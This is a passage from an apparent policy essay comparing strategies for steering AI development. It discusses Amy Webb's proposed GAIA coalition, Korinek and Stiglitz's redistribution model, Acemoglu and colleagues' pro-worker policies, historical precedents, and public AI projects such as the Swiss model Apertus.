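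It is unclear whether GAIA could force a company to do anything. Axios' *The companies that broke AI may be the ones to fix it* (2019) reported that Webb wanted a body with enforcement power. A month later, in CXOTalk's *Emerging Technologies 2019*, she described a coalition held together mainly by economic incentives that would develop tools and guardrails rather than act as a regulator. A voluntary coalition could only expel a member that ignored it, so GAIA would need the backing of national laws to stop a release. Comparing GAIA to the IAEA doesn't resolve the question, because IAEA inspectors report violations and leave the penalties to governments and the UN Security Council.

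Webb named no budget for GAIA in these interviews. She wanted more public money for basic research, and Jude notes in *Shaping AI's future* that she also proposed that the companies share the cost of new, less biased training data. If the companies also paid for GAIA's tests, GAIA would depend on the firms it was meant to check.

Some of GAIA's proposed principles, like other statements of principle, don't change the incentives they are meant to counter. One is that the nine companies "must prioritize safety above speed", but by Webb's own account they choose speed because investors reward it.

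### What the plan asks of everyone else

Webb wants the US government to adopt a national strategy, pay for research and bring AI expertise into its agencies. But in an excerpt that NYU Stern published in February 2019, she says the government can't offer enough to draw AI specialists away from well-paid jobs.

Her requests to the companies are more specific. *Amy Webb on the Future of AI* (Lew, 2019) reports that she asks investors to give developers more time and let them spend part of the research budget on assessing risks. She also asks companies to recruit more widely and consider making their systems compatible. Compatibility would make users less dependent on a single supplier, but each company would lose some of the customers who stay only because leaving is hard.

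Another idea is to pay people a fraction of a penny each time a company uses their data. Webb argued in GZERO Media's *Big Brother is Watching You* that this would cost the companies little, placate regulators and let them use the data more freely. Such payments would redistribute money rather than steer AI development, and they might even loosen the limits on surveillance.

The plan gives the public the least to do, although it depends on public support. In another excerpt, published by NYU Stern in March 2019, Webb says the companies will not change course without "a groundswell of support from us". But her advice to readers, which includes reading the companies' terms of service, takes up only about three pages, going by the page references in Morris' review of *The Big Nine*. Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence* called this part "somewhat perfunctory".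 Webb also asks readers to stop pressing for higher quarterly profits, but, as ProSPER replied, that pressure comes from large investors and hedge funds.

### Why anyone would have joined

Webb told HuffPost that national rules were multiplying and could be "incredibly damaging" to the companies. She said they might accept smaller losses inside a cooperative framework to avoid that damage.

Suppose joining GAIA would cost a company $2 billion in delayed products, and the regulation it fears would cost $10 billion. Joining pays only if it lowers the chance of regulation by more than 20 percentage points. One company out of six probably can't achieve that alone. If the others join and regulation becomes less likely, a company that stayed out benefits equally and releases its products sooner. Lobbying may also be cheaper. Lowering the chance of regulation by one percentage point would be worth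 $100 million to this company, which is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

Webb expected public pressure to become too strong for lobbying to work. But she weakened the threat of regulation by telling CXOTalk that country-level AI regulation was "a terrible idea", because specific rules would soon be out of date. Companies have little reason to make concessions to avoid a law that their critics also oppose. ProSPER noticed a related contradiction, since Webb compares AI to public goods such as roads and clean air, which governments regulate.

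Companies have more reason to join GAIA if they all have to join at once. Anthropic's condition for slowing down is that the whole industry does too, as one would expect from a company that wants coordination but fears falling behind if it slows down alone. GAIA could have provided that coordination if it had been able to bind every member.

Governments had their own reasons to hesitate. Webb thought the United States would join GAIA only if membership did not bring regulation that held back growth, and China only if its economy "still wins". But in her optimistic scenario, China joins after its economy has weakened. A Chinese official who read the book could reasonably have seen GAIA as a way to contain China. Webb's fallback was to go ahead without China and use the members' combined economic weight, but then GAIA could not slow the rivalry that drives the two worse scenarios. As HuffPost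 pointed out, countries outside both camps had little to gain except a choice of sides. Later proposals for alliances of middle powers try to offer them more.

### How the plan looks in late 2026

Webb was largely right about who would own the infrastructure, since four of her six American companies are among the main owners of AI compute. But she missed some of the companies that would use it to build the leading models. Her nine companies don't include OpenAI, Anthropic or China's Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model. She also considered Nvidia and Huawei but left them out because their work was "narrow", and Nvidia is now a major supplier and investor in the industry.

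The newcomers are also a reason to doubt Webb's diagnosis. She attributes the hurry to listed companies' duties to their shareholders, yet Anthropic competed at the frontier for years before it listed. Private investors, the cost of compute and the fear of losing to rivals can evidently produce the same hurry, and a reform aimed only at quarterly reporting would not have addressed those pressures.

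The plan's timetable now looks much too slow. Webb told CXOTalk in 2019 that fundamental change would come over "five to seven decades", and her scenarios run to 2069. If AI keeps progressing at the pace METR has measured, an alliance that spent twenty years agreeing on standards might finish them too late.

Several international bodies now do parts of GAIA's work. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists a network of government safety institutes, expert groups convened by the United Nations and Britain, and a binding Council of Europe convention from 2024. These bodies can share tests, summarise evidence and commit governments to common rules, but none can stop a company from releasing a model worldwide. According to the newsletter Card Catalog, a newer multilateral body is linked to Shanghai, and its norms may diverge from those of Western-led bodies. This arrangement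 is closer to the two separate tracks Webb feared than to the single alliance she wanted.

### The strategy in *Power and Progress*

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson trust the companies less. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology has spread prosperity widely only when people outside the elite had enough power to influence its use. Their strategy is to change the narrative about what technology is for, build countervailing powers, and adopt policies that redirect innovation. A countervailing power is an organised group, such as a union or a campaign, strong enough to bargain with dominant companies. The policies include subsidies, tax changes and breaking up the largest technology firms, which Webb dismissed as "totally impractical".

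One of their models is the American Progressive movement of around 1900. The journalist Ida Tarbell began publishing her investigation of Standard Oil in 1902, reformers organised, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company's breakup. The example suggests a plausible order for the strategy, in which public opinion shifts, groups organise, and then the law changes. It also suggests that this takes a long time.

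Critics such as the economics writer Noah Smith doubt that anyone can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or make them more valuable. If they are right, a government could subsidise the wrong technology. The two economists' later work with David Autor only partly resolves this problem. An official could tell their two aircraft-maintenance tools apart by their designs, but if the cleaners' assistant and Amazon's Flex share a technology, subsidising it would support both. Rules about how employers use a tool, or unions that can bargain over it, would work better in that case.

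The strategy also relies on unions at a time when AI may weaken them. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, strikers lose much of their bargaining power, so workers would have to win a say over the technology before it can replace them.

| Part of a roadmap | Webb | Acemoglu and Johnson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | Investors and the Chinese state push companies to neglect the public interest | A narrow elite chooses the technology and its uses |
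| Actors able to act | Named, but with weak reasons to join | Named, but unions may be losing strength |
| Means | GAIA, with unclear powers and no budget | Specific policies, though officials may struggle to pick the right technology |
| Order of steps | A sequence inside the optimistic scenario, running to 2069 | A rough order taken from history, without dates |
| Signs of failure | Warning scenarios, but no point at which to abandon GAIA | Missing |

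Signs of failure would have been easy to add. Webb could have said that GAIA would count as a failure if no company delayed a product at its request within three years. Acemoglu and Johnson could have proposed withdrawing a subsidy if, after five years, the employers who received it had cut skilled jobs as fast as employers who did not.

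## Changing what pays

Governments already strongly influence which AI is profitable by setting taxes, buying software, funding research and enforcing competition law, even though they struggle to hire the specialists they would need to build advanced AI themselves. In the earlier example of two projects, a subsidy worth about 30 was enough to make the company choose the one society preferred. To set such a subsidy, an official has to know which inventions deserve it. Economists have answered this question in the most detail for inventions that affect workers.

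### What makes an invention good for workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which innovations a society should want if it cares about how income is distributed. Their model compares firms, which choose whatever technology produces the most output, with an imaginary planner, who chooses whatever produces the most welfare. The planner will give up some output for a technology that raises the incomes of people who need the money more.

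In the simplest form of the model, which Korinek and Stiglitz set out in a 2021 version, the planner cannot tax one group to pay another and can only choose the technology. The best choice satisfies this condition:

Σᵢ θᵢ × uᵢ′(cᵢ) × (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ) = 0

- Σᵢ means adding up over every person i.
- θᵢ is the weight the planner gives to that person's welfare.
- cᵢ is what the person consumes, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the welfare that one more unit of consumption would add. It is normally larger for poor people.
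- F is total output, ℓ is the economy's labour and capital, and A is the technology, such as the share of tasks that machines perform.
- F_ℓA is how much a small change in A raises or lowers the earnings of each kind of labour and capital.
- ℓᵢ is how much of each kind the person has to sell.

The term in brackets is the change in one person's income when the technology shifts slightly. The planner weights each gain or loss by how much the money matters to that person, and stops shifting the technology when the weighted gains and losses cancel out, whereas firms stop when a further shift would add nothing to total output, whoever receives the income.

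Korinek and Stiglitz apply this to automation. In their model, each task is done by either machines or people, and the share of tasks done by machines equals the share of income that goes to the machines' owners. Suppose capital makes up 40% of the economy's resources, workers' welfare has a weight of 80%, and doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to that person's welfare.

| | Firms choose | Planner chooses |
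| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks automated | 40% | 30% |
| Total output | 100 | 97.7 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 68.8 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 28.9 |

The planner gives up about 2% of output to raise workers' income by 15%. This result depends heavily on the weights. A planner who gave owners' welfare a weight of 40% would automate exactly as much as the firms do.

In this framework, an invention is better for workers if it makes their labour more productive instead of unnecessary, if it helps to make goods that need a lot of labour, and if the workers it helps are poorly paid. But a tool that makes workers more productive can still lower their pay. Suppose an app that matches drivers with passengers lets each driver complete 20% more trips, and fares fall. If passengers then want only 10% more trips, the market needs about 8% fewer hours of driving. Korinek and Stiglitz think something like this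 happened to ride-sharing drivers. Conversely, if production requires both machines and people, better machines raise wages relative to the return on capital. An official who subsidised every tool that assists workers and taxed every machine would therefore make mistakes.

### When redistribution works better

In the table, owners lose about 11 and workers gain about 9, so 79% of what the owners lose reaches the workers. A government whose taxes and benefits deliver more than 79 cents of each dollar to workers would do better to not steer automation and redistribute the proceeds instead. Steering is therefore worth more where the safety net is weak. In the 2025 version, Korinek and Stiglitz derive this result in general form. If moving money between people costs nothing, the best technology is the one that produces the most output.

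As AI lowers the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, because workers are poorer and each extra dollar matters more to them, and because a government that already redistributes a lot finds it harder to redistribute more. Eventually, wages become too small a share of income for raising them to help workers much. Suppose a labour-friendly design raises wages by 10% but reduces output by 1 unit. Workers gain 6 units if wages total 60, but only 0.5 if wages total 5. In the second case, the government could help workers more by forgoing the design and giving them the extra unit of output, even if 40% of it were lost in the transfer. Beyond this point, Korinek and Stiglitz recommend more redistribution, and say that any remaining steering should aim at human well-being instead of workers' productivity.

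The threshold is a mathematical condition, not a date, so a government can't wait until it has passed to set up the new institutions. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek proposes steering AI now while building those institutions. One is a "seed" universal income, which would start small and grow automatically with non-labour income. If AI keeps improving as fast as METR has measured, steering it to support wages could be worthwhile only for a short time, in which case the seed income would matter more.

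Other economists put more trust in the tax system. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes an economy in which AI lowers the wages of the workers it can replace while total output grows, and shows that taxing the workers who gain can leave everyone better off. But its model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, so transfers do no damage. Korinek and Stiglitz wouldn't steer AI development in that economy either. Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, find that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only limited taxes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find a role for a temporary tax on robots, which should fall to zero once today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, have retired.

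So the disagreement is mostly about how well redistribution works in practice. It works worst across borders. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American model has no claim on American benefits, and the Philippine government can't easily tax the model's owners. For people in that position, the choice of technology may matter a great deal even if the United States has an excellent safety net.

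### Nine policies for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine measures for governments that decide to steer AI development. The first is to use public spending on health care and education, where the government is already a very large customer. Public insurance paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023. Public money covers 92% of spending on schools and 39% of spending on higher education.

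Acemoglu and colleagues want federal and state governments to set goals for AI that supports teachers and health workers, and to buy tools that meet them. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, could also pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. Developers would then have a reason to make a diagnostic assistant for nurses, because they would earn money from every clinic that used it. Acemoglu and colleagues don't want the federal government to write the software or dictate how teachers use it.

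The percentages somewhat overstate this leverage because thousands of local districts spend the money for schools separately, not as a single large customer. Any buyer also needs staff who can tell a good tool from a bad one, so the second policy is a federal AI division that would advise other agencies.

The third policy is research grants. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "surely enough money to move the needle". OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about 17 times as large, so grants of this size won't redirect the training of frontier models. They could do much more for research on how people and AI work together, which needs far less computing. Some human-AI pairs outperform either alone and others do worse, and a company that sells full automation has little reason to find out why.

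Public money can also protect weak ideas from competition. The fourth policy is therefore to award prizes for results, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, instead of buying to a fixed specification. China goes further and subsidises many rival companies in a favoured industry, most of which eventually fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this would be politically tolerable in the United States, where the failure of a single company, Solyndra, embarrassed the government for years. Solyndra, which made solar panels, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million.

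The fifth policy is to tax labour and software equally, because the American tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for automating. Suppose the tax is 25% on a worker who costs 100 before tax and 5% on a program that does the same work. The firm will buy the program at any pre-tax price up to 119, even though a program that costs more than 100 uses more resources than the worker. With a tax of 15% on both, it will buy the program only if it costs less than 100. A great advantage of this policy is that nobody in government has to judge which inventions are good for workers.

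The effect may not last long, however. If AI prices fell at the rate Roodman found, a program that cost 119 would cost 100 in about 25 days. The real delay would be longer, because the costs of installing and supervising software fall more slowly. But equal taxes will mainly affect work where people and software cost nearly the same, and some other tax has to replace the revenue lost by cutting taxes on labour.

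Competition policy is the sixth proposal. Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter scrutiny of mergers, and action against companies that sell below cost to drive out rivals. If large companies can't buy every promising start-up, founders have less reason to build what those companies want to buy. But investors often back a start-up because they hope to sell it to a large company, so stricter merger rules could reduce the number of inventions as well as change their direction.

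The other three policies concern workers' own position:

- Unions and other organisations would have a say in how employers use AI, and safety rules would limit untested systems and intrusive monitoring.
- New property rights would give people some control over the use of their work as training data. This would include employees whose employer records their work to train a replacement.
- Looser licensing rules would let nurse practitioners, for example, use AI to do work that the law reserves for doctors.

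The licensing proposal partly conflicts with the aim of making expertise more valuable, because it would make nurses' skills worth more but doctors' skills less scarce. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades. The policy may still be right, since nurses earn less than doctors and patients would get cheaper care.

### "We Must Act Now"

Acemoglu also signed "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement that some people call the Stanford letter. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and the first roughly 200 signatories included 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Korinek was on leave and working at Anthropic at the time, a company that any steering would affect.

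The signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They call for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI, and ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study its economics, but they don't name a tax, a budget or a deadline. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, and that the organisers got broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague". The signatures are good evidence that steering has become a respectable aim among economists, but they don't show that Krugman and Cowen would support the same tax.

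### Car patents and solar panels

The best evidence that prices can redirect invention comes from the car industry. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) sorted the industry's patents across 80 countries into "dirty" ones for combustion engines and "clean" ones for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Carmakers sell in different countries, so a fuel tax in one country affects some more than others, which made it possible to separate the effect of fuel prices from worldwide trends. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

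They also found path dependence. Companies tended to produce more dirty patents if they already had many or were surrounded by other inventors of dirty technology. A government that waits therefore makes its own task harder. If AI is similar, steering it early would be easier than steering it later.

A fuel tax works well partly because fuel is easy to measure. A government can tax every litre and let carmakers work out whether batteries, hydrogen or smaller engines are the best response. AI's harm to workers has no similar unit that a government could tax. A tax on computing would fall equally on a model that replaces mechanics and a model that trains them.

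Governments can also pay for a product until it becomes cheap, as they did with solar power. In 2000, Germany guaranteed for 20 years that producers of solar electricity would receive a price well above the market rate. Other countries adopted similar schemes, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. German households paid much of the early cost through their electricity bills, and buyers around the world benefited from the lower prices.

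This works because manufacturers learn by producing. Suppose a clean product costs 100, its established rival costs 40, and the clean product's cost falls by 20% each time total output to date doubles. Over four doublings, the cost falls from 100 to 80, 64, 51 and 41. It reaches 40 after about 4.1 doublings, when total output is 17 times what it was at the start. If manufacturers had made a million units at the start, they would need to make about 16 million more. A government that covered the difference between the cost and 40 on each of those units would spend about 220 million in total, after which the product would need no subsidy.

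The calculation assumes that the rival's price stays at 40. In that case, if output doubles every year, the clean product catches up in 4.1 years. If the rival's price instead falls 10% a year, catching up at the same growth rate takes 7.8 years and about 220 times the original output. If it falls 47% a quarter, as the price of AI at a fixed level of performance does, total output would have to grow about sevenfold every quarter to stop the gap from widening. No subsidy could sustain that for long. Frontier models also gain new abilities, so a subsidised competitor could lose its customers even if it matched last year's price.

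This objection is strong against subsidising an alternative to frontier models in the hope that it will eventually win in the market, but much weaker against subsidising products that use those models. A disease detector for crops or an assistant for nurses can run on whichever open-weight model is currently best, so rapid progress at the frontier makes the subsidised product cheaper too. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, models a similar effect in energy. If knowledge spills over from dirty technologies to clean ones, the clean ones can catch up without the massive intervention that economists usually think necessary.

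### Electronic health records

Acemoglu and colleagues' main example of public purchasing power is the spread of electronic health records in American hospitals. Only about 10% of hospitals had them in 2009. The HITECH Act, passed that year, offered hospitals money to adopt the records and later penalised those that had not. Within a decade, nearly all hospitals had them. A similar subsidy for internet connections in schools, which began in 1996, helped bring wireless internet to 95% of public school classrooms by 2021.

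These figures show that the government can get institutions to buy technology quickly, but they count the hospitals and classrooms that have it and don't measure how many people's work improved. Electronic records give clinicians legible prescriptions and automatic warnings about dangerous drug combinations. But doctors and nurses have complained for years that the software makes them spend hours entering data, much of it for billing. Hospitals often couldn't exchange records with each other, and in 2016 Congress passed another law to stop deliberate blocking of the exchange.

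The incentives help to explain this. The government paid for "meaningful use", which officials defined largely as a list of tasks, such as recording patients' details in a standard form, so software companies built products that completed the list. Hospital managers, not the clinicians who had to use the software every day, chose it and received the payments. The payments did not depend on whether the software made clinicians' expertise more valuable.

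A health service buying an AI assistant for nurses could hold back a third of the price until nurses were spending a fifth less time on paperwork, with inspectors checking that the records had not become worse. Paperwork time is quick to measure, so it could give an early indication of whether the software works, as blood counts did for treatments in leukaemia trials.

### The AT&T decree

The Bell System, the AT&T group that dominated American telephones, was also one of the country's great inventors. In 1956 it settled a lawsuit alleging that it had shut competitors out of the telephone equipment market. Under the settlement, called a consent decree, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

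Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated that follow-on invention rose by 17%, mainly from young and small companies. The increase lasted only outside telecommunications.

So the decree changed the direction of invention, but it hardly helped in the market that the lawsuit was about, probably because Bell still ran the telephone network and made its own equipment. Start-ups could use Bell's transistor patents in hearing aids and sell them to anyone, but they had no buyer for a better telephone switch, even with a free licence to make one.

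A court order like the one that opened Bell's patents would achieve less with AI. A patent has to explain publicly how an invention works, so a competitor needs only permission to use it. A leading AI company's advantages come more from its computing power, data and secret methods, which a patent licence would not supply. Forcing the company to publish its model weights would help more, but good open-weight models are already available, so the gain would still be smaller than it was with Bell.

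The telecommunications result may be the more useful lesson. Free access to a technology does little for inventors who have to reach customers through the dominant company. Even Anthropic relies on online marketplaces run by its competitors, and a small developer of tools for mechanics may rely on them more. Rules that stop marketplace owners from favouring their own products could help such a developer more than another free model would.

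### Whether officials can choose well

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked "We Must Act Now" for urging policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". According to Axios, he is glad that no policymaker steered the steam engine, and he says the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Acemoglu replied that AI needs redirecting because the pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work. His reply criticizes the present direction but does not address whether officials could find a better one.

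Governments did influence steam power, so Cochrane's history is too simple. In 1775 the British Parliament extended James Watt's patent to 1800, which rewarded Watt and held back engineers with rival designs. But the example also supports Cochrane's wider point, because Parliament was responding to a request from Watt and his business partner, and it's far from clear that the extension helped the technology.

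The economists' own examples show how hard the choice can be. Korinek and Stiglitz count augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks as a labour-friendly technology. Acemoglu and colleagues describe almost the same device, a hard hat that directs an untrained worker to repair an aircraft, as an example of AI that is not pro-worker. The two teams have different workers in mind. The device helps newcomers who could not otherwise get the job, but it harms certified mechanics whose training used to be scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz's condition can in principle settle the matter by weighing the newcomers' gains against the mechanics' losses. To apply it, an official would need to know, before the product existed, how many people are in each group, what they earn and how demand for repairs would respond.

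Some policies require much less knowledge than others. Equal taxes on labour and software require no judgment about any product, and neither does a rule against marketplace owners favouring their own products. A contract that pays for shorter paperwork requires a judgment about one goal in one workplace. A national subsidy for "pro-worker AI" requires officials to sort thousands of products into good and bad, and the hard hat example suggests they would often get it wrong. Cochrane's objection is very strong against such a subsidy but fairly weak against equal taxes.

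The same subsidy would also attract the most lobbying. If lobbying raises a company's chance of winning a $1 billion subsidy by ten percentage points, the company can profitably spend up to $100 million on lobbying. Companies would spend some of that money persuading officials that an automation product is an assistant, which would not be difficult if the definition is as loose as the examples suggest. Small developers may have better products but couldn't afford to match this spending.

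Governments can reduce this problem by paying only after independent measurement and by setting an end date in advance, though companies that depend on a subsidy will lobby to extend it. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Industrial Policies*, Stiglitz (2025) defines industrial policy as government intervention that affects what an economy produces, and how and where. On that definition, a tax code that favours software over staff is already an industrial policy, and the companies that benefit from it have good reason to defend it. Unlike a new subsidy, which would give companies something more to lobby for, taxing software and staff equally would remove an advantage they now lobby to keep.

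## Public AI

Taxes, purchases and subsidies leave companies in charge of building AI. Governments can also build or fund some of it themselves, as they have long done with roads and libraries. Public AI means AI computing, data or models that are publicly accessible, serve public purposes and are accountable to the public. Several countries have started public AI programmes, but their budgets are so much smaller than the companies' that the results are a poor guide to what a large programme could do.

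### Three tests and a scale

Sieker and colleagues give the fullest definition in the white paper they wrote for the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation. They apply three tests:

- **Public attributes:** anyone can use the system and inspect it, for example because its licence and technical standards are open.
- **Public functions:** it serves a public goal, such as research or education, particularly one that the market neglects.
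- **Public control:** the public oversees it, pays for it or produces it. State ownership is one way to do this, but not the only one.

A system needs all three, because a company can use open software for purely private purposes, and a closed private system can serve a public goal until its owner decides otherwise. Few projects meet all three, mostly because they depend on commercial chips and data centres. Sieker and colleagues therefore also rank projects on a six-level scale.

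| Level | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A company's component that anyone can use | PyTorch, software for building AI that Meta released |
| 2 | A company's platform with a public purpose | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data |
| 3 | Public computing | The European Union's AI Factories |
| 4 | A component that a public or non-profit body provides | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings |
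| 5 | Open data, code and model, but commercial computers | OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | Open data, code and model on public computers | Alia, a Spanish model trained on a supercomputer in Barcelona |

The scale's order is debatable. It ranks the Allen Institute's model above a government-owned supercomputer, even though the institute is not under public control and relies on Google and Nvidia for computing, as Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out. The scale mostly measures how much of its technology a project opens up, so a high level does not guarantee public control.

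A company's open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, ranks low as public AI. Anyone can download it, but Meta does not publish the training data, and only Meta decides what the next version is for.

A state-funded model that nobody uses is harder to classify. If researchers trained it on a public supercomputer and published everything, it would reach level 6 but still fail the test of public functions, because a model serves no public goal until somebody uses it. The project may have trained some good engineers, but a government could train them more cheaply in other ways.

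A public computer that start-ups can rent is at level 3. Sieker and colleagues consider its public attributes unclear unless the operator attaches conditions to its use. Without conditions, a start-up could use cheap public chips to build a closed advertising product, and taxpayers would have paid for more of what the market already supplies. A contract could instead require the start-up to publish its model so that others can build on it.

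### What a public body would supply

The agriculture ministry that wanted a phone tool for diseased millet would need four things, and a public body could supply any of them.

The ministry needs little computing in this case because it only has to adapt an existing image model, which takes a few chips and perhaps a few days. Sieker and colleagues want public computing centres to prioritise fully open projects and coordinate with each other, without trying to match the companies' spending.

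The photographs of diseased plants matter more, since no company has a reason to collect them. Data is also where a public body depends least on commercial suppliers. Some datasets can be free to everyone. For others, Sieker and colleagues suggest a data commons, a shared pool whose members decide who may use it and how. Millet farmers, for example, could let public researchers use their photographs free of charge but ask a pesticide company to pay. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, explains that although copying data does not use it up, a pool still needs rules because somebody has to check, document and store the data, and the pool will decay if everyone takes from it and nobody contributes. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that fishing and irrigation communities kept shared resources going for centuries when the users made the rules,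 monitored each other and punished offenders in proportion to the offence.

Sieker and colleagues propose one strong general "capstone" model and many smaller specialised ones. The ministry could also start from a company's open-weight model, but then it could not check what went into the training data.

The last item is running the finished model for its users. A small image model can run on the farmer's phone at almost no cost to the ministry, but a large language model needs servers that somebody has to pay for every day.

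### What it costs to use a free model

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that, because of this cost, open models alone will not widen access to AI. Traditional open-source software runs on an ordinary computer, so anyone can use it, change it and share the result, but the weights of a large model are "inert" until somebody provides chips, software and engineers.

Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters, shows roughly what it costs to run a public model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, too much for any one of the 94-gigabyte chips that ran it at launch. The server had eight of these chips, according to *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* by CUDO Compute, which supplied the server. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a server like this costs about $175,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it.

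Adapting a model is expensive too, and the companies have an advantage that grows with use because they learn from their users' corrections and ratings. When many hosts run an open model, each host keeps what its users wrote, and the developers see little of it. The Apertus team is trying to get around this. In September 2026 it agreed with the Swiss company Proton that users of Proton's assistant Lumo could volunteer their feedback to improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

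Tan and colleagues argue that openness is not enough, citing monthly downloads in January 2026. One small version of Llama had about 6 million, while Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profits, had 900,000 and 170,000. CLAP, an audio model from the non-profit LAION, had 14 million. LAION had access to public supercomputers, and Tan and colleagues conclude that public support can help a non-profit match companies. The comparison is suggestive at best, because CLAP does a specialised job that few companies compete to do, and an automated system may download the same model many times.

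Tan belongs to two organisations that stand to gain from public funding of this kind, the Public AI Network and Current AI. One objection to the argument is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that hosts and developers can change their minds. They cite a report that Meta will release no more open Llama models and note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool in April 2026.

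This answer is only partly convincing for ordinary use, because if one host raises its price, another can offer the same model, and prices have been falling fast. It is much more convincing for future models, which nobody can download if companies stop releasing them, and for the feedback that open developers never receive.

### Apertus after a year

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 with its training data and code. The centre provided over 10 million hours of chip time for Apertus and related research, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Renting that much chip time at $2.50 an hour would cost about $25 million. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 averages more than that every five hours.

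Users downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The project's team knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. The migration office in the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate residents' personal documents. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Apertus to Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what data a model had learned from. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10% for other current models.

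Apertus is much weaker as a general assistant. Ibrahim reports that in the team's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter version scored well behind the top open models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, although the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website calls Apertus competitive with them. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, estimated that the first version launched about two years behind the best American models.

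The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, in a search tool that answers questions about the city, and found its answers more useful than the earlier version's. But they still stuck less closely to the sources than commercial models' answers did, and Liip had not yet used Apertus for any client. Liip says the live version of the tool runs on the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

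More money would not close the whole gap, because the developers train only on data that they can disclose and that copyright allows them to use. This excludes much of the data that companies use.

At the rate Roodman measured, the price of a fixed level of performance falls about 170-fold over two years, so a public model two years behind offers abilities that companies sell for very little. Ticino also didn't need a public model to keep its data confidential, since it could have run an American or Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. Apertus adds knowledge of the training data, attention to small languages such as Romansh, and a development team that answers to public institutions. These matter a great deal to researchers and some public offices, but probably not to most people who want a chatbot.

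### Who runs it, and who pays

Anyone can try Apertus without their own server through the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that runs public models free of charge. Its suppliers include Amazon's cloud business and the national computing centres of Switzerland and Australia, according to Public AI's *Try Apertus*. Public AI names Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as the utility's funders.

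The Utility is small and depends heavily on others. AWS News Feed (2026), summarising a post by Amazon's cloud business, reports "thousands" of users a day. In Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), the team says it was relatively new to hosting when it started and that Amazon's engineers helped it work out how many servers it needed. Swiss researchers trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, which puts it at level 6, but a person who reaches it through Amazon's servers is using something closer to level 5.

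According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility*, the Utility plans to cover its costs with donated chip time, advertising subsidies and, it hopes, government money. Advertising is an awkward choice because, if it became the main source of income, the Utility would have the same reason as Meta to build whatever advertisers want.

Users can also fund and govern the service themselves. Members of the Inference Cooperative pay at least $5 a month, and each receives a $15 allowance and a vote. The cooperative can cover these allowances only if enough members pay more than the minimum or leave part of their allowance unused, and it expects to change its prices as use grows.

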